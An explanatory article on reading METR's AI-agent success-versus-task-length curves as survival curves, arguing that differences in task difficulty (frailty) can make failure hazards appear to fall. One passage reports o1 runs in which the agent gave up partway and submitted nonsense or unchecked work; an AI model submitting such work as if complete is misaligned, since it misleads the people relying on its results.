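# Why an AI agent's failure rate can seem to fall with task length: task differences and frailty in success curves

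## What does a success-versus-length curve measure, and what is a hazard rate?

An AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools such as a command line and returns the result of each action to it. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. An agent that nearly always finishes a five-minute programming job may finish half of the one-hour jobs and hardly any of the eight-hour ones. The success rate plotted against task length falls in a smooth curve, much like the survival curves that medical statisticians draw for patients and engineers for machines.

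Since 2025 several analysts have treated success-versus-length curves as survival curves. They count a failed task as a death, fit survival models to the curve, and infer how an agent's risk of failing changes as it works through a task. But tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and demographers have known for decades that a mixture of high-risk and low-risk cases can make a survival curve look as if the risk were changing. These hidden differences are called frailty. How much frailty explains the curves of AI agents depends partly on where those curves come from.

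### How METR builds the curve

Most of the data come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three suites. HCAST has 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench has seven eight-hour research problems in machine learning. The team wrote the third suite, SWAA, which has 66 single-step tasks that take between one and 30 seconds. One three-second task is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files as a guide. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulation run thirty times faster.

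The length of a task is its human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR had professionals in software, machine learning and security attempt the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves, and every RE-Bench task has a fixed rating of eight hours. Human times therefore contain errors, which also affect the curve.

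Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and every run ends as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets a threshold: for HCAST the target score that the human professionals were aiming at, for RE-Bench the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The last step is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

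Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and the regression estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how steeply the curve falls on either side of h. The regression weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family of similar problems, so that large families do not dominate. This method gives a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (2025). The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

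The horizon comes from the fitted curve, and it can differ from what the raw success rates would suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes in March 2025, but *How to game the METR plot* reports that it passed almost 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. It passed none between two and four hours. Because the fitted curve has to decline smoothly across all lengths, its 50% point was lower than the results for one-to-two-hour tasks alone would suggest.

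In January 2026, METR released a second version of the suite with 228 tasks, having added 73, removed 15 and revised 53 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of these have measured human times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) counts 41,629 runs in the public data for the first version and 24,008 for the second. METR now launches six runs per task, and it considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the current suite, which has too few tasks that the newest agents fail.

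A 50% success rate at a given length could mean that the agent has an even chance on each task of that length, or that it always solves half of the tasks and never the other half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a result between the two. GPT-5 had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve is thus an average over tasks with very different odds of success. The pooled curve, S(t), is the average success rate over all tasks whose human time is t.

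### Survival, hazard and three families of curve

Survival analysis deals with the time T until some event, such as a death or a breakdown. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard λ(t) is the rate at which the event happens at time t among the cases that have lasted that long. Suppose that 80 of 100 machines are still running after ten hours and that four of them stop during the next hour. The hazard is then about 4/80, or 5% per hour, although only 4% of the original machines stopped in that hour. In symbols,

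λ(t) = −S′(t)/S(t)

The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from zero to t, and it determines survival through S(t) = exp(−H(t)). A cumulative hazard of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, corresponds to 50% survival.

In the simplest case, the hazard rate λ is constant and survival follows the exponential curve S(t) = exp(−λt), as in radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for METR's data, with the 50% horizon as the agent's half-life. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks should succeed on 81% of twenty-minute tasks, because it has a 90% chance of getting through the first ten minutes and, if it does, the same chance of getting through the next ten. The success rate falls to about 66% at forty minutes and 43% at eighty.

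The formula treats a task as a long chain of subtasks, not necessarily equal, in which failing any one means failing the whole task. Under a constant hazard, treating an hour of work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks gives the same result, because only the total human time counts. The agent's progress so far doesn't matter either, so an agent three half-lives into a very long task has the same chance of getting through the next half-life as it had of getting through the first.

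The Weibull curve allows the hazard to change with time. Its form is S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s is the scale and κ is the shape, and its hazard is (κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1). If κ = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential. If κ is below 1 the hazard falls with time, and if κ is above 1 it rises. Doubling the task length multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^κ instead of by 2. With κ = 0.6, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time drops to 35% when the length doubles, compared with 25% under a constant hazard.

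METR's own curve belongs to neither family. Writing out the logistic formula gives S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which statisticians know as the log-logistic survival function. Its hazard is

λ(t) = (β/t) · (t/h)^β / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This hazard falls from the start if β is 1 or less, and rises before falling if β is above 1. Far beyond the horizon it approaches β/t for any β. The log-logistic formula therefore guarantees a falling hazard at long enough lengths, whatever data the curve is fitted to. Kwa and colleagues took their method from psychometric testing, which uses a logistic curve to relate a person's ability to the difficulty of a question and is not concerned with hazards.

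The table compares the three families for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. The shape and slope values are illustrative.

| Curve | Success at 15, 60 and 240 minutes | Hazard per minute at 15, 60 and 240 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 84%, 50%, 6% | 1.16%, 1.16%, 1.16% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 74%, 50%, 20% | 1.21%, 0.69%, 0.40% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 75%, 50%, 25% | 1.32%, 0.67%, 0.25% |

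With a falling hazard, the agent's success rate is lower than the exponential curve's on short tasks and higher on long ones. The success rates in the Weibull and log-logistic rows stay within five percentage points of each other, although their hazards at 240 minutes differ by more than a third.

### What is unusual about reading this curve as survival

In a clinical trial, researchers follow each patient through time and record when any deaths occur. The same patient can be at risk in week 5 and again in week 20. In METR's data, by contrast, the agent attempts each task at only one length. No one observes how the agent is doing thirty minutes into a one-hour task, or what would happen if the task went on for another hour.

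Survival analysts call a similar kind of data current status data. The researcher examines each subject once and learns only whether the event has already happened, as when a pathologist checks each laboratory animal for a tumour at a single age. Such data can yield a survival function, provided that the age at examination is unrelated to how prone the animal is to tumours. For METR's tasks, the counterpart of that age is task length. But a two-hour task is a different task from a one-hour task, with different content and often from a different suite, rather than the same task inspected later.

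A true survival function can never rise, because deaths are never reversed, but average success can rise with length if the longer tasks in the sample happen to suit the agent better. Only the fitted formula forces a steady decline. Changes in task content can also cause sudden drops, such as the one Kwa and colleagues note between the SWAA suite, whose tasks take under a minute, and the HCAST suite, whose tasks take over a minute.

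The hazard rate here is also measured in human time, so a hazard of 1% per minute means 1% for each minute a person would take on the task. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write in one go code that a person would build up in stages. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks, and an agent with that horizon may work for far less than two hours, or for longer. There may be nothing in the agent's run that corresponds to the human's fortieth minute, so a hazard that falls with human time does not necessarily fall with the number of steps the agent takes.

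Finally, the pass/fail data behind a success curve record whether a run failed, but not when. In METR's standard scaffold, a run continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit, and the scoring code marks it as a pass or a fail only after that. It is often unclear whether a run failed at a single moment, because very few of the tasks penalize single mistakes and an agent can make an error early, notice it and repair it. When Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by the model o1, they classed 16 as premature abandonment, where the agent gave up partway and submitted either nonsense or work it had not checked. A reader can tell roughly where such a failure happened from the transcript.

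Some agent studies do record when an event occurs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents through episodes of up to 20 steps and records the step at which each agent first makes a claim, which ends the episode. Agents that never make a claim are censored at step 20, meaning that the event had not occurred when observation stopped. These records allow a direct calculation of the hazard at step 12, which is the share of agents still going after step 11 that make a claim at step 12. The event in that study is a claim rather than the failure of a software task, but an ordinary survival analysis of METR's data would need the same kind of record.

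### The prefix assumption and the two hazards

To read the pooled curve as a survival curve despite these gaps, an analyst has to assume that a task of length t behaves like the first t minutes of a longer task of the same kind. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. If it holds, one-hour tasks show what happens in the first hour of eight-hour tasks, and a sample of tasks of many lengths can stand in for one long task observed from start to finish. Zhao notes that analysts cannot test the assumption with horizon data, because the data never contain the same task at two lengths.

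The assumption is plausible for some work, such as a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems done in a row, which would satisfy it almost by construction. But METR deliberately excludes such cases. It counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and wants its long tasks to be coherent units that nobody can trivially split. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. The first hour of such a task is probably a poor match for a self-contained one-hour task.

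Short tasks also include time for reading the instructions and submitting the work. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. A ten-minute task therefore includes a submission, which can go wrong, while the first ten minutes of an eight-hour task do not include one.

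Two different quantities are therefore called hazard. The within-task hazard is the rate at which an agent fails at each point in a given task, if it has got that far. It might be higher in the first hour than in the fifth, for example. The pooled hazard is the result of applying the formula −S′(t)/S(t) to the pooled curve as if the curve described a single task. Suppose an agent passes 60% of thirty-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks. If the pooled curve is read as a survival curve, one in six of the runs that survive the first thirty minutes fails in the next thirty. But this figure compares two sets of tasks. No run was recorded surviving thirty minutes and then failing, because the runs on thirty-minute tasks ended at that point and the runs on one-hour tasks have no recorded state at half-time.

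Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that the risk of failure falls during a task. This is a claim about the within-task hazard, but the evidence for it is a pooled hazard. The two are equal if the prefix assumption holds and all the tasks share the same hazard. The second condition is hard to believe, because among tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved a third and never solved another third.

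## Why have analysts concluded that the hazard falls during a task?

In May 2025 Ord argued that the hazard is roughly constant, which would give each agent a half-life. He changed his mind after Gus Hamilton, in a January 2026 blog post, fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a falling hazard for every model. In February 2026 Ord concluded that the hazard falls.

### The case for a constant hazard

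Ord modelled a task as a chain of subtasks, and the agent has to pass every one. He took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents. They fitted better than METR's log-logistic curves for some agents, worse for others, and about as well overall. The exponential has one free parameter and the log-logistic has two, so Ord thought the exponential more plausible before looking at any data. He did not compare the fits formally, but said that someone should.

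He also checked the gap between the 80% and 50% horizons. Under a constant hazard λ, an agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length −ln(p)/λ, so the ratio of the two horizons is

t₈₀/t₅₀ = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, reports a wider gap across all the models, with 80% horizons roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons. A Weibull curve gives that ratio when κ is about 0.7.

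The ratio is weak evidence either way, because METR does not measure the 80% horizon separately. METR calculates it from the fitted curve as h · (1/4)^(1/β), so a ratio of 0.25 just means that the fitted slope β is 1 (METR, 2026). Until March 2026, METR's fitting code penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This penalty may explain some of the shortfall from 0.32.

Ord cautioned in a footnote that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human time. The curve for the whole suite would then be an average of several exponential curves. Such an average has a thicker tail than an exponential, and its hazard appears to fall even if the hazard is constant within every task.

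Another early response also divided tasks into subtasks but did not treat them as a chain. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, named after a statistical model of contests such as chess games, proposes that a long task is hard mainly because it is more likely to contain one very hard subtask. In this model, the task gets one random number for each of its n subtasks, the agent gets m random numbers, and the agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. The chance of success is m/(m + n). If the number of subtasks is proportional to human time, this formula gives METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. The slopes fitted to 14 language models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and 12 were below 1.

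A log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 has the hazard 1/(h + t), which falls to half its starting value at the 50% horizon. The hazard falls even though the agent in this model doesn't improve as it works. The agent draws its numbers once per attempt, and attempts that succeed on long tasks tend to be those with a high draw. Ord replied that he saw the constant hazard as a first approximation and a null hypothesis, and that he expected something to beat it eventually.

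### Hamilton's Weibull fits

Hamilton used the Weibull curve because it allows the hazard to be constant or to change. He fitted Weibull and logistic curves to each model's results. He estimated the uncertainty in each κ with the bootstrap, which refits the curve to many random resamples of the data. Every κ was below 1, significantly so according to Ord. In early February, Hamilton repeated the analysis with METR's newly released data, which included Claude Opus 4.5, and reached the same conclusions.

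Zhao gives Hamilton's range of κ for state-of-the-art models as 0.6 to 0.9, while Ord describes the values as clustering around 0.6. The value for people was lower, at about 0.37. With a κ of 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the human time doubles, so at the sixtieth minute it is about a fifth of what it was at the first.

Newer models had a larger scale s but almost the same κ as older ones. A larger scale stretches the whole curve, so every horizon grows by the same factor. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' estimates that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Halving the hazard at all times doubles every horizon only if the hazard is constant. With a κ of 0.6, it would make every horizon about 3.2 times as long. The web version of Ord's 2025 essay mistakenly says that the doubling holds whatever the shape of the curve.

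The data do not show that the Weibull is the right curve. It fitted better than the logistic for seven language models and worse for seven others. METR later tested how well a range of curves, including the Weibull, predicted an agent's results on a family of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and most of the logistic curves did similarly well. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, which suggests that estimating a slope for each model adds more noise than information. For the same reason, small differences in κ between agents probably mean little. The Weibull and logistic curves differ sharply for very short tasks, where success rates are close to 100%.

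The choice of family also affects whether the hazard appears to fall throughout a task, because a log-logistic hazard with a slope above 1 always rises before it falls. Zhao estimates a slope above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's first data release, but for only one of 20 in the second. In the first release, GPT-5 has a slope of 1.11 and a horizon of 121 minutes, so its pooled hazard rises for about the first 17 minutes of human time and then falls.

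### Why Ord changed his mind

Ord found it convincing that every model had a κ significantly below 1. If the pooled hazard were constant and the estimates merely noisy, some of them should have been above 1. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains.

The agreement between many models is good evidence against chance, but weaker evidence about what happens during a task, because all the agents attempted largely the same tasks. If the suite mixes easy and hard tasks of the same length, the mixture lowers κ for every agent. The agreement therefore shows that something consistently flattens the curve, but the cause could lie in the tasks.

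Ord also drew the practical lesson that agents do worse than his half-life model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and better on longer ones. This holds for new tasks drawn from the same mix, whatever the reason for the flatter curve. Predicting the average success rate on four-hour tasks from that mix therefore doesn't require knowing whether the hazard falls within each task.

Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like κ, which would explain why its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was unremarkable. He was puzzled to find that its κ was similar to that of other agents, and he suspected noise. This is plausible given how uncertain the 50% horizon was. In a note on the limits of the metric, METR (2026) puts it at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

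### From a falling curve to a safer agent

The argument that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed needs four premises:

1. Across METR's tasks, success falls with human time along a curve whose Weibull shape is below 1.
2. A survival curve with that shape has a falling hazard.
3. The prefix assumption holds, so short tasks behave like the opening stretch of longer ones.
4. Tasks of the same length have the same hazard, so the average curve describes each of them.

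The first premise is an empirical finding and the second is mathematics. Together they establish that the pooled hazard falls, at least if the Weibull describes the data reasonably well. Concluding that the hazard also falls within a task requires the third and fourth premises, and curve fitting provides no evidence for either. Ord's 2025 caveat was a doubt about the fourth premise, but he does not return to it in his February 2026 essay. Zhao objects to the step from the pooled hazard to the hazard within a task, because data from a set of different tasks cannot distinguish a hazard that changes within tasks from one that differs between them.

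The difference affects how often a supervisor should check on an agent. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a κ of 0.6 passes 35% of two-hour tasks. If all four premises hold, a run that has survived the first hour of a two-hour task has a 70% chance of surviving the second, compared with 50% for the first. A supervisor could then reasonably check less often as the run continues. If the third or fourth premise is false, the same success rates do not justify checking less often.

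### Could the risk really fall?

One reason the within-task hazard might fall is that the agent gets better at avoiding or repairing mistakes as it goes along, perhaps because it has written tests or learned its way around the code. If agents can repair their mistakes, a failed subtask need not end the run, and Ord's chain is too pessimistic. But an agent that repaired the same share of its mistakes throughout would have a lower constant hazard, not a falling one.

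Studies of agents' step-by-step records show that agents recover in a minority of the runs that go wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. Software-engineering agents often recovered without recognising their own errors, because feedback from the environment exposed the problem. Computer-use agents tended to notice the error but stay stuck.

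*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. (Its first author is not the Zhao who wrote the paper on within-task hazards.) Agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs, but that figure leaves out the 1,184 runs that failed. If every failed run also contained an error, agents recovered in about 27% of the runs where something went wrong, which is close to the figure from Rahman and colleagues.

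Neither study shows agents getting better at recovery later in a run. Rahman and colleagues instead found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. They conclude that errors spread, which would tend to raise the risk as a run goes on. Some of that ratio may come from mixing tasks, since wrong steps will cluster in runs on hard tasks even if no error causes the next.

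Early hurdles are another possible reason. Every task begins with understanding the specification, and an agent that gets this wrong may be doomed however long the task is. Suppose that 10% of runs misread the task at the start and that the hazard is constant afterwards. The success curve is then

S(t) = 0.9 · exp(−λt)

A Weibull curve fitted to these success rates would have a κ below 1, because doubling a task's length does not double the initial risk. The risk does fall in this case, but only once, at the beginning, so it is no lower in an agent's fifth hour than in its second.

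METR's note contains a sign of such a fixed risk. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and these failures make the fitted logistic curve much shallower. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. By METR's formula, the slope rose from about 0.6 to above 0.9. For this model, failures on short tasks therefore account for much of the apparent decline in the hazard. Misread instructions could cause such failures, but a few short tasks may also be unusually hard for the agent.

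Where runs go wrong also fits the idea of early hurdles. Zhao and colleagues had annotators mark the decisive error in each failed run, the one that led to the failure. The median decisive error came at step 7, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. In 30.7% of failed runs the cause was a false assumption about the task or its environment, and in 14.9% the agent ignored or forgot an explicit requirement.

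However, early errors alone do not show that the hazard falls. About 34% of the runs in this study succeeded. At that success rate, if all runs had the same length and the same constant hazard, the median fatal error would occur about 37% of the way through. The observed median is earlier, at roughly 26%, but the comparison is rough because failed runs can stop early or run long. Hard tasks would also produce early errors even if the hazard stayed constant within each task.

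Finally, long tasks may be repetitive. An agent that has converted one file correctly will probably manage the next nineteen, so most of the risk comes with the first file and the hazard within the task falls after it. METR excludes tasks that anyone can trivially split, which removes the most obvious examples, though coherent projects can still contain repeated work. But long tasks might also be easier per minute from the start, for instance because they offer more routes to a solution. The pooled hazard would then fall even if the risk stayed constant within each task.

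## How can the pooled hazard fall when every task has a constant hazard?

Suppose that half the tasks in a suite are hard for an agent and half are easy, and that this is true at every length. On hard tasks the agent's hazard is 2 per hour of human time, and on easy tasks it is 0.2 per hour. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. At 2 per hour, the average run lasts half an hour.) Both hazards are constant, so the agent's risk does not change as it works through a task. The pooled curve is the average of two exponential curves:

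S(t) = ½ · exp(−2t) + ½ · exp(−0.2t)

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Pooled success | Share of successes that are on easy tasks | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.10 |
| 1 hour | 14% | 82% | 48% | 86% | 0.46 |
| 2 hours | 2% | 67% | 34% | 97% | 0.25 |
| 4 hours | 0.03% | 45% | 22% | 99.9% | 0.20 |

The pooled hazard falls by more than four-fifths. An analyst who saw only the pooled success rates and fitted a constant hazard to the 48% at one hour would predict 5% success at four hours, but the true figure is 22%. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and four-hour results has a κ of about 0.5, which looks like strong evidence of a falling hazard.

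The example's 50% horizon is 54 minutes and its 80% horizon is 13 minutes, close to METR's estimates of 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that a very simple mixture can account for the gap between the two horizons.

### Deriving the decline

If task i has a constant hazard λᵢ, the agent's chance of success on it at length t is exp(−λᵢt), and the pooled curve S(t) is the average of these chances. Differentiating each term brings down a factor of −λᵢ, so the pooled hazard is

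−S′(t)/S(t) = Σ λᵢ exp(−λᵢt) / Σ exp(−λᵢt) = Σ wᵢ(t) λᵢ

where wᵢ(t) = exp(−λᵢt) / Σⱼ exp(−λⱼt).

The pooled hazard is therefore a weighted mean of the tasks' hazards, and each task's weight is proportional to its chance of success at t. At the start every task has the same weight, so the pooled hazard is the plain average of 2 and 0.2, which is 1.1. At one hour a hard task has a weight proportional to 0.135 and an easy one a weight proportional to 0.819. The weighted mean is

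(2 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 0.819) / (0.135 + 0.819) ≈ 0.46

By four hours almost all the weight is on the easy tasks, and the pooled hazard is close to theirs.

To find the slope, write λ̄(t) for the pooled hazard. Differentiating the weights gives wᵢ′ = −wᵢ(λᵢ − λ̄), so a task loses weight if its hazard is above the current average and gains weight if it is below. The slope of the pooled hazard is then

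λ̄′(t) = Σ wᵢ′λᵢ = −(Σ wᵢλᵢ² − λ̄²) = −Var(λ)

where Var(λ) is the variance of the hazards under the weights at t. A variance can't be negative, so the pooled hazard never rises, and it falls as long as the tasks' hazards differ at all. In the example the variance is 0.81 at the start, 0.39 at one hour and 0.002 at four hours. The decline is therefore steepest at the beginning, and the pooled hazard levels off at 0.2.

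If the hazard within each task can also change, the formula has one more term. *Unobserved population heterogeneity* (Vaupel and Missov, 2014), a review of the mathematics of mixed populations, gives the general rule that the slope of the pooled hazard equals the average slope of the individual hazards minus the variance of those hazards.

The pooled hazard can therefore fall even while every task's hazard rises. Suppose both hazards in the example rise by 0.2 per hour with each hour of progress, so that an easy task's hazard doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first hour. Because both rise equally, the weights at each time are the same as with constant hazards, and the pooled hazard is higher by 0.2t after t hours. It still drops from 1.1 to 0.66 in the first hour and keeps falling until about 90 minutes.

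### Why a surviving run looks safer

If an agent attempted 1,000 long tasks, half of them easy and half hard, 477 runs would survive the first hour, 409 on easy tasks and 68 on hard ones. Of those 477, 344 would also survive the second hour. A run would thus have a 48% chance of surviving the first hour and, if it did, a 72% chance of surviving the second.

The pooled hazard falls because most runs on hard tasks fail in the first hour, so a run that is still going after that is probably on an easy task. Each task's hazard stays constant, with an 82% chance of getting through any given hour on an easy task and a 14% chance on a hard one.

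Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, studied the same pattern in a more general setting. The Lindy effect is that the longer something has lasted, the longer it tends to keep lasting. Ord showed that this arises even when each object has a constant hazard, if nobody knows how large that hazard is. If an atom comes from an unknown radioactive isotope, each hour without a decay is evidence that the isotope has a long half-life, although the atom itself has not changed. Ord calls this an evidential increase in robustness, as opposed to the causal increase that some writers take the effect to mean, in which things grow more robust with age.

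A run that is still on track is more likely to be on an easy task, which can be useful to someone supervising an agent. A supervisor who can confirm that a run is on track after the first hour, but knows nothing else about the task, should expect a 72% chance of success in the second hour and could reasonably check less often. This reasoning fails if the supervisor already knows that the task is hard, because the chance is then 14% however long the run has lasted.

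### Aircraft, convicts and life tables

The best-known early example comes from engineering. Frank Proschan's *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted in 2000) examined 213 intervals between failures of the air-conditioning systems in 13 Boeing 720 jets. In the pooled data, the failure rate seemed to fall as the time since the last failure grew, as if the equipment improved with use. But the paper found that each aircraft's intervals followed an exponential distribution, which means a constant failure rate. The pooled rate fell because the rates differed between aircraft.

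Proschan explained the result with a theorem that a mixture of distributions has a failure rate that never increases if each distribution in it does. He suggested that falling failure rates in other fields might have the same cause. Differences in failure rate are hard to see by eye, because even a constant rate produces very uneven intervals. *Lecture Week 10 Supplement* (Lindqvist, 2005) lists intervals of 194, 15, 41, 29, 33 and 181 hours for one of the aircraft.

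Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations* (1985), trace some of the idea's roots to a study of judicial decisions that Cournot published in 1838. In the 1950s, researchers on labour turnover used the idea to explain why workers who had been in a job longer were less likely to leave. One group divided workers into movers and stayers, while another let the tendency to leave vary continuously across workers. Vaupel and Yashin note that researchers in different fields discovered much of the mathematics independently.

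Demographers adopted the word frailty from *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979). In its model, each person has a fixed multiplier on their risk of death at every age. The frailest people tend to die first, so the survivors become more robust as the cohort ages. Vaupel and colleagues concluded that standard life tables, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. If the tasks in an agent benchmark differ in the same way, the pooled hazard rises less, or falls more, than the hazard within each task.

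*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) then made the problem accessible with examples containing only two groups. One example is released convicts, who become less likely to reoffend as time passes. Each person's risk may fall, or there may be two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant risk. In the paper's figure, 80% of the population has a hazard of 0.06 and the rest has a hazard of 0.01. The observed hazard starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01 as the high-risk group shrinks.

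Vaupel and Yashin were especially concerned about judging interventions. They describe a treatment that lowers frail patients' risk by a constant amount and does nothing for robust patients. Even in a perfectly randomised trial, the treatment would seem to wear off, because both the treated and untreated groups would gradually lose their frail members.

An analyst can make the same mistake when judging an upgraded agent. Suppose an upgrade halves the hazard on the hard tasks in the two-class example, from 2 to 1 per hour. Pooled success rises from 48% to 59% at one hour, but only from 22% to 23% at four hours. A different upgrade, which halves the hazard on the easy tasks, raises pooled success by about 4 percentage points at one hour and 11 points at four. Each upgrade lowers the hazard by the same amount throughout the tasks it affects, but an analyst who treated all the tasks as alike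 might conclude that the first upgrade helps the agent early in a task and the second helps it later.

Vaupel and Yashin suggest that researchers can tell when hidden differences are important by looking for cases where theory and evidence about individuals point to a different pattern from the population's. Agents may be such a case. Their wrong steps cluster, which hints at a rising risk, while the pooled hazard falls. However, hard tasks could also explain the clustering.

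Ord's 2023 paper extended the argument from two groups to a continuous range. If constant hazards are spread evenly between zero and some maximum K, the pooled curve is

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt)

For large t this is close to 1/(Kt), and the pooled hazard is close to 1/t. The decline continues indefinitely only if some hazards are arbitrarily close to zero. Otherwise the pooled hazard eventually levels off, as it does at 0.2 in the two-class example. Ord also found that the effect persists if each object's hazard rises as a power of time, but not if it rises exponentially. He cites this paper in his 2025 caveat about averaging over easier and harder tasks.

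*Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) has since used frailty to model how long AI agents take to complete tasks. It gives each task a hidden multiplier, with a mean of 1, to represent unobserved difficulty. The event in this model is completion, not failure, so a low multiplier means a harder task. All agents working on a task share its multiplier, so a long completion time for one agent is a sign that others will also be slow.

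### Gamma frailty and METR's curve

Real tasks probably have a range of hazards rather than just two. A frailty model allows this range to be continuous by giving each task the hazard Zλ, where λ is a baseline hazard common to all tasks and Z is the task's frailty, with mean 1 and variance v. A task with Z = 2 has twice the baseline hazard, and one with Z = 0.5 has half. The pooled curve is the average of exp(−Zλt) over the distribution of Z.

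Demographers often assume that Z follows a gamma distribution, a family of distributions for positive numbers. Vaupel and Missov give several reasons for this choice. The distribution can take many shapes, the survivors' frailties also follow a gamma distribution at every age, and the average has a simple formula. With a = 1/v, the density of Z is proportional to z^(a−1) · exp(−az). Multiplying this density by exp(−zλt) replaces a with a + λt in the exponent, and integrating over z gives

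S(t) = (a / (a + λt))^a = (1 + vλt)^(−1/v)

The pooled hazard is λ/(1 + vλt). If v is zero, all tasks are alike and the success curve is exponential. For any larger v, the pooled hazard falls as t grows, even though every task has a constant hazard.

When v = 1, the gamma distribution becomes an exponential distribution of frailties, and the formula reduces to

S(t) = 1 / (1 + λt)

If we write h for 1/λ, this becomes 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's log-logistic curve with β = 1. A suite of constant-hazard tasks with this spread of difficulty would therefore produce the kind of curve that METR fits, and more data would make the fit look better. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same curve for a different reason.

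The table shows how the variance changes the curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Variance of frailty, v | Success at 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours | Pooled hazard at 1 and 4 hours, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84%, 50%, 6% | 100%, 100% |
| 0.1 | 84%, 50%, 8% | 93%, 78% |
| 0.5 | 82%, 50%, 14% | 71%, 38% |
| 1 | 80%, 50%, 20% | 50%, 20% |
| 2 | 76%, 50%, 28% | 25%, 8% |

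A variance of 0.1 has little effect at these lengths, while a variance of 1 more than triples success at four hours compared with identical tasks. With a variance of 1, a task at the 90th percentile of frailty would have a hazard about 22 times that of a task at the 10th percentile. The two-class example, where the hazards differ by a factor of ten, has a variance of about 0.67 on the same scale.

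The shape of the frailty distribution also matters, especially at low success rates. Vaupel and Yashin compared distributions with a variance of 1. When 10% of a cohort is still alive, the cohort's hazard is a tenth of the baseline if frailty is exponential, but about 30% of the baseline if frailty is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of Z follows a bell curve.

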